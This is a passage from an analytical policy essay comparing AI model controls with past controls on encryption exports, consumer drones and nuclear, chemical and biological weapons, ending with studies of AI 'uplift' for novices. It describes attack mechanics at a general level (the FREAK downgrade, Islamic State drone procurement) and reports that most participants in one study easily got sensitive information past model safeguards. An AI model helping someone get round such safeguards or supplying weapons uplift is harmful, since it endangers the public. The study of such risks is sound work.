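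The appellate ruling that still stands, in Junger's case, establishes that source code is protected speech. The court did not decide how strong that protection is or whether the licensing system was lawful, and the Supreme Court never took up either question. Commentators in 2026 often claim more. The Garrison Center's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* argues that the government may not control AI models because they are code and code is speech. The argument relies on the ruling that the Ninth Circuit withdrew, and it ignores the fact that people can read source code but not model weights. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, writes that the disputes of the 1990s settled that the government can control intangible code. That also goes too far, since the government changed its rules before any court gave a final answer.

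### Counting the foreign products

Opponents of the controls said that foreigners would buy encryption elsewhere. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey by a team based at George Washington University, found 805 hardware and software products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers stronger than the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the 56-bit American standard of 1977. At least 54 products used one of these stronger ciphers, the Swiss-designed IDEA, which had a 128-bit key.

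The researchers posted requests on newsgroups and mailing lists and read trade magazines and buyers' guides, but they found most of the new products through web searches. They had little time and money, and some of their funding came from Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls. One of the researchers worked for a company that sold security software. They concentrated on finding new products and checked only some of the older entries, so the list may include products no longer on sale. Most importantly, they counted products without measuring how many people used them. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which found that American companies still dominated the world software market and that some foreign products were weaker than labeled.

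*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the 1999 survey when American officials were again considering limits on encryption. It found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. Schneier and colleagues note that very few had been on the 1999 list, so the products on the market had largely changed in 17 years. The drop from 805 foreign products to 546 probably means little, because neither list was complete, and the 2016 team was sure it could find dozens more.

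The 1999 survey shows that buyers outside the United States had plenty of choice in encryption products by then. Schneier and colleagues also conclude from it that the controls "did nothing to reduce" the availability of encryption around the world, but the survey can't show that, because nobody knows how many products there would have been without the controls. There might have been more American products and fewer foreign ones. Brokat, for example, a German company founded in 1994, broke into internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers, and a few years later it had half the European market.

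### Determined users and default settings

Anyone who badly wanted strong encryption could get it. PGP was free, and after 1991 the controls probably delayed a motivated user by weeks at most. Netscape, whose browser popularised encrypted web connections, made a 40-bit version for export and a 128-bit version for Americans. According to a textbook published by Packt, the company could not keep the strong version in the United States because anyone could download the browser. Developers abroad could also write their own code from published designs. Blowfish, a cipher by the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier, has keys of up to 448 bits. *Because We Can* (Weeraman, 2026) notes that the free operating system OpenBSD used a version of Blowfish written in Germany, outside the reach of American rules. A criminal or militant group could have used any of these if a member made the effort to learn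 how.

Most people don't take that trouble and use their software's default settings. Diffie and Landau argue that the controls worked well on these users, including Americans, whom the export rules did not cover. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making two versions of a product was expensive, especially when they had to work together, and foreign customers could tell they were getting the worse one. Security is also hard to add to a finished product. Many companies therefore sold the weak version to everyone. Even the 1996 government study said the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of ordinary software.

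It is harder to say how long the export controls held encryption back. Diffie and Landau write that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years, but for most of that time the market for encryption was almost entirely military, so there was little private demand to suppress. They also concede that companies would have paid to make separate domestic and export versions if American customers had wanted security badly enough, and most customers evidently did not. Amazon's revenue rose from about $16 million in 1996 to $1.6 billion in 1999, while most encrypted web connections relied on weak 512-bit public keys. Default encryption did not follow quickly after the controls were gone, either. In 2010, Facebook had half a billion users and still left ordinary connections to its site unencrypted.

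The controls therefore explain part of the delay, and probably a larger part for browsers and office software than for websites. Eight years passed between the 40-bit deal and the January 2000 rules, a reasonable upper limit on the time ordinary American products lost while the controls were in force. Intelligence agencies gained from that delay because they collect messages in bulk and most people never changed their settings. The delay was less useful against the criminals and terrorists whom officials mentioned in public, because they had a reason to look for stronger encryption.

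### Weak modes that outlived the rules

Some of the harm from the export limits came later. Engineers had built deliberately weak "export-grade" modes into the protocol that secures web connections so that American and exported software could communicate. No rule required these modes after 2000, but many servers and browsers still supported them.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK that exploited this. When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the server a list of the ciphers it can use. An attacker between the two could replace that list with a request for export-grade encryption. A server that still supported it would reply with a temporary 512-bit public key, and several popular browsers accepted the key even though they had not asked for it. The attacker could then factor the key and alter the traffic. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) identifies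 a vulnerable server connected to the Australian state's online voting site. The state's election began less than two weeks after FREAK was disclosed.

A related attack, Logjam, targeted another way of agreeing on keys, for which the export modes used 512-bit primes. Many servers shared the same prime, so an attacker could do the slowest part of the calculation once and reuse the result against all of them. *The problem of popular primes* (2016) reports that 8.4% of the million most popular websites were open to the attack. Mail servers were more exposed. In a scan described in *No Need for Black Chambers* (2015), more than a million hosts used a 512-bit prime for export ciphers, and nearly all of them used the same one.

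These figures count the servers that attackers could have exploited, not the attacks that took place. The people who left obsolete modes switched on for 15 years are also partly to blame. But the modes existed only because of the export rules, and they weakened connections for people the policy never targeted. The modes have been slow to disappear, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) still checks websites for export ciphers, which it describes as "trivially broken".

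### The comparison with AI

In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use two of Anthropic's newest models, and commentators soon brought up the encryption controls again. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, cites them as proof that restricting dual-use security technology hurts defenders. EFF, a digital rights group that fought the controls in the 1990s, argues that restricting AI models raises the same free-speech concerns as those controls did. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had already compared AI with cryptography in 2018, noting that both run on general-purpose hardware, consist of immaterial algorithms, have many legitimate uses and can protect as well as harm.

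The comparison with encryption is strongest on who bears the burden. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. The encryption rules had similarly affected Americans when US software companies sold one weak version to all their customers. Saxe's complaint that such orders take tools away from defenders therefore has some historical support.

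The comparison with AI is weaker on whether the capability would have spread anyway. A competent programmer can rebuild a cipher from its published description, so a German version of Blowfish could exist without anyone exporting American code. An AI model's published description does not include its weights, and producing them takes a training run far beyond what one programmer could do in their spare time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the Biden administration set a threshold of 10^26 computational operations when it briefly placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control in January 2025.

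A hosted model also differs from a program that users already have on their own machines. Corgea's *The Crypto Wars Are Back*, a post by a security company that opposed the June order, concedes that a served model has a "real chokepoint" and that restrictions on it are easier to enforce than those on encryption ever were. The post also argues that attackers were never going to apply for an export licence. This was a good objection to the controls on PGP, since criminals could get a copy without asking anyone. It is less persuasive for a hosted model, because attackers must get past the company that runs it or find an equivalent elsewhere.

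Hoefer says a government might test whether a model adds to what an adversary can already get, or only whether it has a dangerous capability. The encryption rules used the second test, since officials could refuse a licence even if similar software was available abroad. Hoefer's best argument for that test is that nobody can recall a capability once it has spread. But the main ideas behind strong encryption had been in print since the 1970s, so by the 1990s it was too late for that kind of caution.

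Publishing a model's weights removes most of the differences between AI models and encryption software. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that open weights resemble encryption more than centrifuges, because people can copy and distribute open weights and encryption software instantly, and concludes that governance should shift towards hardware. The resemblance is close for a model already on the internet, but an old model becomes less useful as defenders get newer tools. A 128-bit cipher without design flaws is about as useful today as it was in 1991, because nobody needs a stronger one.

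Controls on AI could also differ in timing. The United States restricted encryption exports long before academics published strong designs in the 1970s, but it failed to gain control of publication, and anyone could then build on the published designs. A new model's weights start out on the servers of the company that trained it, so for a while there is only one holder to persuade or regulate.

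## Commercial drones: consumer products in the hands of armed groups

Drones are physical goods, like machine tools, so they should be easier to control than encryption software. But by the mid-2010s shops around the world were selling camera drones for a few hundred dollars, and the main international rules on unmanned aircraft covered only much larger machines.

### Rules written for missiles

In 1987 seven governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. It now has 35 members, who follow common export guidelines but make their own licensing decisions. The strictest rules cover rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km, and members are supposed to refuse nearly all such sales. Looser rules cover aircraft that can fly 300 km with a smaller payload.

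These limits covered large military drones such as the American Reaper. For years the United States would sell armed drones only to a few allies. Jordan and Saudi Arabia bought theirs from China, which is not a member. In 2020 the United States stopped applying the strictest guideline to drones slower than 800 km/h.

Consumer drones fall far below the MTCR's limits. DJI, the Chinese company that holds over 70% of the market, sells a delivery drone for about $17,000 that can carry 30 kg for 16 km. That is 6% of the MTCR's payload limit and 5% of its range limit. The Wassenaar Arrangement has lower limits, covering drones that can stay up for an hour, or for half an hour if they can also take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46 km/h. Most camera drones of the mid-2010s flew for less than half an hour, and DJI rates many newer ones for winds of up to 43 km/h. Stricter limits would have required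 licences for huge numbers of drones that farmers, surveyors and wedding photographers use.

Small drones also improved quickly. Across 22 DJI models sold between 2013 and 2024, the maximum distance between drone and controller grew by about 1.5 km a year. The first Phantom had a range of 1 km, and two models from 2023 had a range of 20 km. Flight time rose by about 1.4 minutes a year and top speed by about 2 km/h. The trend in speed is weak, partly because the sample mixes crop sprayers with racing drones. The figures are DJI's own, from tests in good conditions, so a drone in a city would do worse.

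Ease of use mattered at least as much as range. In *Off the Shelf*, Chávez and Swed (2020) describe Rezwan Ferdaus, an American who planned to attack the Pentagon with model aircraft before the FBI caught him. His aircraft needed a long runway, carried little and flew unsteadily. Newer consumer drones take off vertically, steady themselves and avoid obstacles, so the manufacturer's software does much of the work that once required a trained pilot. An early example came in 2011, when a Canadian veteran brought Libyan rebels a small commercial drone in a backpack. The rebels needed "barely a day of training", according to someone with a stake in the company that made it. *Violent Nonstate Exploitation of Commercial Drones*, also by Chávez and Swed, reports that only the more capable armed groups used drones before about 2013, but that a much wider range of groups could do so afterwards.

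### The Islamic State's drone programme

The Islamic State, which held large parts of Iraq and Syria from 2014 to 2017, brought about most of this change. The fullest public account of its drone programme is *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018), a study from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy.

The best-documented buyers were Siful Haque Sujan, a Bangladeshi who had run technology companies in Wales, and his brother, Ataul Haque Sobuj. American court filings describe orders for drone parts, rocket parts and counter-surveillance equipment, placed with at least nine companies in the United States and Canada between October 2014 and August 2015. Sujan usually paid through PayPal and often used invented names, such as Peter Soren. Several parcels went to Sanliurfa in Turkey, an hour's drive from a border town that the Islamic State controlled.

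The purchases appear to have been legal, and the sellers apparently asked few questions. One company accepted the same order twelve times in a single day, totaling more than $16,000. Routine checks stopped a few orders. Another seller cancelled one because the delivery address did not match the PayPal account, and Turkish officials held and returned a different shipment.

Investigators believe the Islamic State wanted this equipment mainly for defence against American drones. Its own drones came from elsewhere. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons found in war zones, traced nine captured drones to seven sellers in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait. One was bought from an Indian website in August 2016, activated that November, apparently in Britain, and found soon afterwards in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar. None of these sellers had supplied the two brothers.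 That brings Rassler's count to at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, and it suggests several purchasing networks were involved.

Holding territory allowed the group to turn scattered purchases into a programme. It had captured factories, tools and explosives, and a central authority set specifications for its weapons and collected production figures from the workshops. It managed drones similarly. A brigade under its manufacturing committee issued a four-page form for each flight, with checklists and space for comments afterwards. Completed forms from 2015 show that planning began at least a year before the attacks became frequent. According to its records, the group spent thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment.

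In October 2016 an Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish soldiers. By the following spring, during the battle for Mosul, the group was carrying out 60 to more than 100 drone attacks a month. General Raymond Thomas, who led US Special Operations Command, recalled a day with 70 drones in the air, when his side could respond only with small-arms fire. Military officials believed the attacks killed more than a dozen people in all. Injuries were far more common, and a surgeon in Mosul estimated his hospital alone was treating at least ten people a day.

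### What ended it

Monthly reported sightings had fallen to seven by September 2017. Rassler's dates help show which pressures could have caused the fall.

| Date | Pressure on the programme | Drone attacks |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | A drone strike kills Sujan; police arrest associates in Britain and Bangladesh | No known deaths yet |
| Spring 2017 | DJI blocks its drones from flying over much of Iraq and Syria and announces compulsory online activation | 60 to more than 100 a month |
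| June 2017 | Fighting continues in Mosul and Raqqa | Still daily near Raqqa |
| Summer 2017 | American aircraft bomb depots, workshops and pilot schools; Iraqi forces retake Mosul | Falling |
| September 2017 | Police arrest Sobuj in Spain and others in Bangladesh and Denmark | Seven sightings |

The first arrests came ten months before the first deaths, so they did not prevent the campaign, though they may have delayed it or made it smaller. The second round came when the attacks had almost stopped. DJI's restrictions were in place while the attacks were still frequent. The military campaign remains a possible explanation for the decline. American strikes destroyed several drone sites and killed eight commanders who, according to the US military, obtained, armed and distributed the drones. Over the same months, the group lost the cities where it had its workshops, and more jammers reached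 the front. Nobody can separate the effects of the bombing, the lost territory and the jammers, although the group could replace a supplier much more easily than a city.

Rassler still thinks governments neglected the supply side, and the twelve identical orders support that view. Better checks on parcels bound for the Syrian border would have cost sellers little and would probably have slowed the group for a few weeks while it found other addresses.

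### How far the practice spread

The technique remained in use after the programme ended. Iraqi units had copied it by April 2017, an unusual case of a method spreading from a small actor to a state. That October, Mexican police arrested four men who had a drone carrying an explosive.

Chávez and Swed, whose research group is at Texas Tech University, searched news archives, academic work and the web for incidents involving armed groups and drones. They recorded the group, the place, the date and whether each plan went beyond intention. By 2020 they had found 40 armed groups that used drones, on every continent except Antarctica. Their later study, *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, compared 998 groups between 1995 and 2019 to see which adopted drones. Links with other armed groups were the best predictor. Iranian sponsorship, frequent attacks and involvement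 in the drug trade also made adoption more likely.

Forty groups would be only about 4% of the 998, even though almost any of them could have afforded a drone at the time. The importance of links suggests that many groups lacked know-how, or someone to show them that the idea worked, more than they lacked the hardware. But these are correlations from public sources, and a group that films its attacks for propaganda is much more likely to appear in the data than a gang that uses a drone to watch for police.

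Recorded attacks have clearly risen since then. One open-source tally lists 1,122 drone attacks by armed groups from 2006 to 2023, nearly all of them after 2016 and 91% in the Middle East and North Africa. Annual attacks fell from 252 in 2017 to 35 in 2018 as the Islamic State's campaign collapsed, then rose unevenly to 265 in 2023. The 2017 figure is probably too low, since at Rassler's monthly rate there would have been 252 attacks in about three or four months. The American terrorism database GTTAC lists 810 attacks from 2018 to September 2024, with about 1,300 deaths. That is fewer than the other tally has for a shorter period, probably because GTTAC includes only incidents that meet a legal definition of terrorism.

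### Large armed drones

Some of the attacks in these counts involved much larger drones than shops sell, including long-range models that Iran supplied. In their 2020 data, Chávez and Swed found that only three armed groups had military-grade drones: Hezbollah, Hamas and Yemen's Houthis. Iran sponsored all three. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2024), Iran also supplied armed drones to Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

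Armed groups got less use from captured military drones than from drones supplied by a sponsor. In 2016 alone, the Islamic State seized 18 military drones, including an American Reaper, but mostly showed them off online. Large drones need trained crews, spare parts and somewhere to operate from. One advanced Iranian model may have flown against American forces in 2017 after insurgents recovered it from a crash, though nobody has confirmed who was operating it.

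Groups with sponsors could do more damage at long range. In January 2019, a Houthi drone killed at least six people at a Yemeni military parade, including the head of military intelligence. The Houthis also claimed responsibility for the attack on Saudi oil plants that September, although American and Saudi officials blamed Iran itself. That attack cut world oil supply by about 5% for several days. Small drones can occasionally do comparable damage. Chávez and Swed attribute an explosion at a Ukrainian arms depot, which caused about $1 billion in damage, to a drone flown by Russian-backed separatists.

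Large armed drones stayed out of most small actors' reach, but the MTCR was only part of the reason. Iran is not a member and ignored the guidelines. The greater obstacle was that a group needed a state to supply the aircraft and help keep it flying, and few states were willing to do so.

### No-fly software and remote identification

The manufacturer of a consumer drone was better placed than any export official to impose limits. DJI introduced geofencing in 2013. According to Fortune (2015), the drone compared its GPS position with a map of restricted areas and would not fly into them. Users with verified accounts could unlock some areas themselves. In 2017 DJI extended the restrictions to large parts of Iraq and Syria.

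Geofencing probably prevented many accidental flights near airports, but it did much less to stop people who meant to break the rules. Safeguards built into AI models that anyone can download have the same weakness. The Islamic State reportedly found ways around the geofenced zones over Mosul, although Rassler doubts whether they worked. The group also built its own drones. The restrictions could also have hindered Iraqi forces, who flew the same kinds of drone.

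DJI has since given up most of this control. DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January 2025 its American apps would replace the enforced zones with warnings, as its apps in several European countries had done a year earlier. The company argues that public rules have matured since 2013 and that the operator should bear final responsibility. It also points to remote identification, which makes enforcement easier.

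Remote identification makes a drone broadcast its identity and position and, in the United States, the location of its operator or take-off point. American regulators began enforcing the requirement in March 2024. The broadcast lets police trace a careless pilot and may deter someone who fears being caught, but it does not stop anyone from taking off. A militant group can use drones that don't comply, and in a war zone there may be no police to trace them. Neither measure is likely to have delayed a determined group for longer than it took to find a technically skilled member or another brand.

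### Chinese and American restrictions

Only China could restrict the supply of consumer drones at the source. Since September 2023 it has required licences to export some high-performance drones and certain engines, cameras and radio equipment. It also forbids exporters to sell any civilian drone for military or terrorist use. In 2024 it dropped a temporary control on some consumer models and extended controls to more components, such as infrared cameras.

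The ban on military use depends on the exporter knowing who the final user is, and a shop that sells two drones over the counter rarely knows. Russia and Ukraine have both kept obtaining Chinese drones through intermediaries. In May 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that China was still selling DJI's Mavic drones to Russia but no longer to Ukraine. The clearest delay was to the American manufacturer Skydio, which had to ration batteries to one per drone for several months after China imposed sanctions on it in October 2024. There is no public estimate of how much longer armed groups have had to wait for drones.

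American restrictions instead limit what comes into the country. Devices that use radio generally need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell them. On 22 December 2025 the agency added all foreign-made drones and their main components to its Covered List, which bars new models from approval. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), models it had already approved could still be imported and sold, and owners could keep flying them. The reasons given for the listing included attacks, spying, data theft and the weakness of the American drone industry.

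Within about two weeks of the ban, the FCC exempted drones on a Pentagon-approved list and those with enough American content. It later exempted toys, as Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) recounts. Steptoe's *FCC Adds Drones to the Covered List* reports that the first two exemptions now run until January 2028 and that existing drones can receive software updates until at least January 2029.

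On 17 July 2026 the agency proposed to stop imports and sales of equipment it had already approved from nine companies, including a maker of farm drones, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands* (Moon, 2026) reports that the agency suspects several firms of reselling DJI's products under their own names. According to *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* (Popa, 2026), a further proposal would withdraw drones with "military-grade" features, whoever makes them. These features include thermal cameras, laser sensors and the ability to fly in coordinated groups. Three popular DJI models would leave the market.

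A drone-training company analysed 3,824 public comments on the feature rule and found that 98.6% opposed it as written (TechRadar, *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it*). People who write to a regulator about drones mostly own or sell them, so the figure does not measure public opinion. But even Skydio, which would gain from the rule, did not fully endorse it. Timm (2026) points out in *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban* that search-and-rescue teams and firefighters rely on thermal cameras. In December 2026 he still described the rule as a proposal.

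These restrictions mainly delay Americans who want a new foreign drone model. Someone in the United States who wants to misuse a drone can still buy an approved drone or a used one. Armed groups abroad hardly need the American market for finished drones, and the rules would not have stopped Sujan's orders, which were for goods leaving North America. The restrictions may do more for the government's other aims, such as protecting data and building up domestic manufacturers.

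### Detection, jamming and interception

Governments could not keep small drones from armed groups, so they put more effort into stopping the drones in flight. The Pentagon began a $700 million emergency programme in response to the Islamic State's attacks. That is far more than the few thousand dollars a month the group spent, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the programme was also meant to counter drones from Iran, China and Hezbollah.

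Small drones are hard to detect because they fly low and show up poorly on radar. Israel's Iron Dome, which was built to intercept rockets, filtered out slow-moving objects to avoid being overloaded. Once a sensor has found a drone, defenders can jam its radio link, take control of it, catch it in a net or shoot it down. A hand-held jammer is useful only if someone notices the drone in time, and a fixed system protects only the area around it. Jamming the radio link also does little against a drone following a preset route.

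Attacking with drones is cheaper than defending against them, though the gap is smaller than people often suggest. An attacker who loses a drone usually loses a few hundred dollars. Israel once used a Patriot missile, which costs millions of dollars, to destroy a drone that had strayed from Syria, but firing a jammer costs almost nothing by comparison. Defenders spend mostly on buying and staffing the equipment. Most systems cost more than $100,000, and some electronic-warfare systems cost hundreds of millions.

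Defence of this kind protects particular places, and attackers can choose others. In a 2020 version of the open-source tally, 71% of attacks were on military or other well-protected targets. In data through the end of 2023, the share for the whole period was 58%, so it was probably lower still among the newer attacks. Better defences may be part of the reason, because armies can afford to put jammers around their bases and few towns or power companies can. The mix of groups using drones also changed over those years, and some newer groups may have preferred civilian targets from the start.

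## Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons: the roles of material and skill

Armed groups were using drones within a few years of the drones going on sale to consumers. By contrast, no non-state group is known to have built a nuclear weapon, although such weapons have existed since 1945. Armed groups have also killed far fewer people with chemical and biological weapons than with guns and explosives. A history that left out these cases and covered only embargoes that were evaded would make every control look hopeless. But very few groups have ever wanted nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and that lack of interest was not the result of controls.

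### The fissile-material bottleneck

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are very hard to make. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosive chain reaction. The rest is chemically almost identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate the two by their tiny difference in weight, repeating the step many times. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and extracting it means handling intensely radioactive fuel behind heavy shielding. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, as roughly enough for a bomb.

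Nuclear weapon designs have been a much weaker barrier than fissile material. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources, and within three years they had a credible design. A group with such a design still cannot build a bomb without fissile material. This is why comparisons between AI chips and uranium appeal to people who want to control AI through hardware.

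Theft would let a group skip enrichment, so much of the effort to keep bombs from terrorists goes into guarding stockpiles. The largest known seizures of smuggled material have involved a few kilograms. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that later attacked the Tokyo underground, instead bought a sheep station in Western Australia and prospected there for uranium. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) treats this work as a complex engineering project. The cult had engineers and, by some estimates, $1 billion in assets, but it never came close to building a bomb.

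### What the Khan network sold

States face the same bottleneck, and Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, helped some of them get around it. In the 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs and supplier names back to Pakistan. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards. Pakistan used machines based on those designs to enrich uranium for its own bomb. From the late 1980s, Khan and a group of middlemen sold designs, parts and advice to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

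The network got around export controls by dividing up the work. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, trading companies in Dubai forwarded goods, and suppliers in several other countries shipped items that looked harmless on their own. The network also gave Libya drawings of a bomb. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts. Libya gave up its programme two months later.

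By then, the controls had been failing for years. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, points out that Iran and Libya were both subject to IAEA inspections and still nearly acquired production-scale enrichment plants before other governments could respond. It concludes that enforcement was poor even in states that followed the export rules, and that controls may not always slow a programme long enough for inspectors to catch it. Arrests put many of the suppliers out of business, but the centrifuge designs and the knowledge of how to use them survived.

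Libya's case also shows how little a buyer can do with parts and drawings alone. It had ordered enough parts for thousands of centrifuges but had only a few small groups of test machines when it gave up its program. Pakistan and Iran, which had more engineers, did much better with similar designs, roughly as the Bucy Report would have predicted.

### Kemp's critique of export controls

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, thinks export controls get too much credit for the small number of nuclear states. In his 2014 article *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, he argues that nearly every state could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled imports. His evidence comes from 21 centrifuge programmes, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). MIT News reports his main finding, that existing policies would not have stopped past programmes from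 developing the technology.

*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), a blog post, quotes Kemp's description of the wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, which employed 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. Toner's imaginary history, in which the uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, has partly come true, because the plant needed to enrich the uranium has shrunk, though the amount of uranium has stayed much the same.

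If most states could build centrifuges and few have built bombs, most must have chosen not to. Small centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect. Kemp concludes that governments may have to rely less on restricting technology and more on changing the reasons states want nuclear weapons.

Supporters of export controls can reasonably reply that controls help even if they don't make a bomb impossible. Iran and Libya paid Khan for machines that, on Kemp's account, they could have developed themselves, so they evidently expected to save time or avoid failure by buying. Controls also force such buyers to smuggle, and smugglers can be caught, as the seizure of the Libyan shipment showed. Peter Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, says American nuclear experts have disagreed since 1945 about whether to restrict supply or reduce demand, and doubts that one article will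 settle the question.

Kemp's argument is convincing for states with competent engineers and a few years to spare. It gives much less reason to worry about small actors. Aum could in theory have afforded a $20 million plant, but it would also have needed a supply of uranium, dozens of skilled people who kept quiet, and a site where police would leave them alone for years. Unlike a government, a cult or militant group can almost never provide all of this.

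### Aum Shinrikyo's chemical and biological weapons

Chemical and biological weapons have no equivalent of enriched uranium. Many starting materials have ordinary uses, and some dangerous organisms occur in nature. Aum is therefore the best test of what a rich and determined group can achieve when material is a weaker obstacle. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, reconstructed its programmes with the help of interviews with key insiders, some of them on death row.

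The cult began with biological weapons. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* recounts that the cult set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and sprayed what it believed was botulinum toxin near American bases, the Imperial Palace and Japan's parliament. The material was harmless, and nobody noticed the attacks. By 1992 the cult had turned to anthrax, which it released over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993. Some pets and birds died and residents complained about the smell, but no human illness was reported. Bleek finds in *CNS Issue Brief* that repeated failure did not discourage the cult.

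The cult had more success with chemical weapons. In June 1994 it released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. On 20 March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders (2016), *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The toll could have been far higher if the sarin had been purer and the cult had spread it less crudely. The cult had also spent heavily on a plant to make sarin by the tonne, but the plant never worked as planned.

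Police pressure caused some of these problems. In January 1995 a newspaper reported traces of sarin near the cult's compound, and the cult destroyed its stock. Two months later, expecting a raid, it hurriedly made a new batch. Until then the cult had operated for years with little interference, partly because Japanese authorities were reluctant to investigate a religious organisation. Earlier police pressure would probably have delayed it more than any restriction on chemicals.

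A group that holds territory has fewer such worries. The Islamic State made crude mustard agent while it governed parts of Iraq and Syria, but its guns, car bombs and drones did far more damage.

### Why the biological programme failed

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the Aum study, attributes much of the difference to skill. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he says a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but someone who works with bacteria needs "a hands-on feel" for growing them, which is a form of tacit knowledge.

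Two scholars have developed this observation into a broader account of biological weapons. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel found that the American scientists who made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002 relied on laboratory skills that they had built up over years and that other laboratories struggled to reproduce. Many commentators had taken the experiment as proof that anyone could now make a virus from mail-order parts. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) examines state programmes, including the Soviet one. When Soviet officials moved production of a weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan, the written procedures were not enough, and experienced staff had to help in person.

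Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that management plays a large role. Skill spreads within a team only if people stay together, share their failures and have time to try again. Secrecy makes all of this harder. Aum managed its scientists badly, promoting people for loyalty to its leader, Shoko Asahara, and moving on to the next agent before it understood what had gone wrong with the last.

A simpler explanation for the anthrax failure is that the cult had obtained a harmless strain without its scientists knowing, as OODA Loop reports. If so, even perfect technique would have failed. The two explanations are compatible, since a better-run team with more experienced biologists might have noticed the problem. But a knowledgeable adviser could correct a factual mistake in a sentence, while a feel for laboratory work takes much longer to teach.

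The only other known attempt of this kind by a non-state actor was the series of anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory who had worked with anthrax for decades. If that is right, the attack succeeded because the attacker already had both the material and the skill. Two cases are too few to show whether material or skill matters more.

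### Does AI help with written planning?

AI might supply the expertise that Aum lacked. Researchers test this by giving some people an AI model and others only the internet, and they call the difference in results "uplift". In an early test, published in 2024, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without AI models from 2023. It found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Later trials used stronger models.

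AI can help novices a lot on written and computer-based tasks. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds, took on programming and design problems lasting up to 13 hours each. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had expert scores for four of the sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

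The comparison with experts probably makes the novices look more capable than they were, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, while the novices had ample time. Most of the eight sets were also multiple-choice or short-answer tests, which are very different from planning an attack. Two other results are more worrying. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so better users could have got more out of them. And 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

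Amazon found much less uplift when it asked people to write complete plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 527 non-experts, most of whom had taken a relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. Each played an attacker in a fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear plot. One group used an unreleased model from the start, another used only the internet, and a third planned with the internet and revised the plan with the model the next day. Experts then graded each stage without knowing which plans involved AI.

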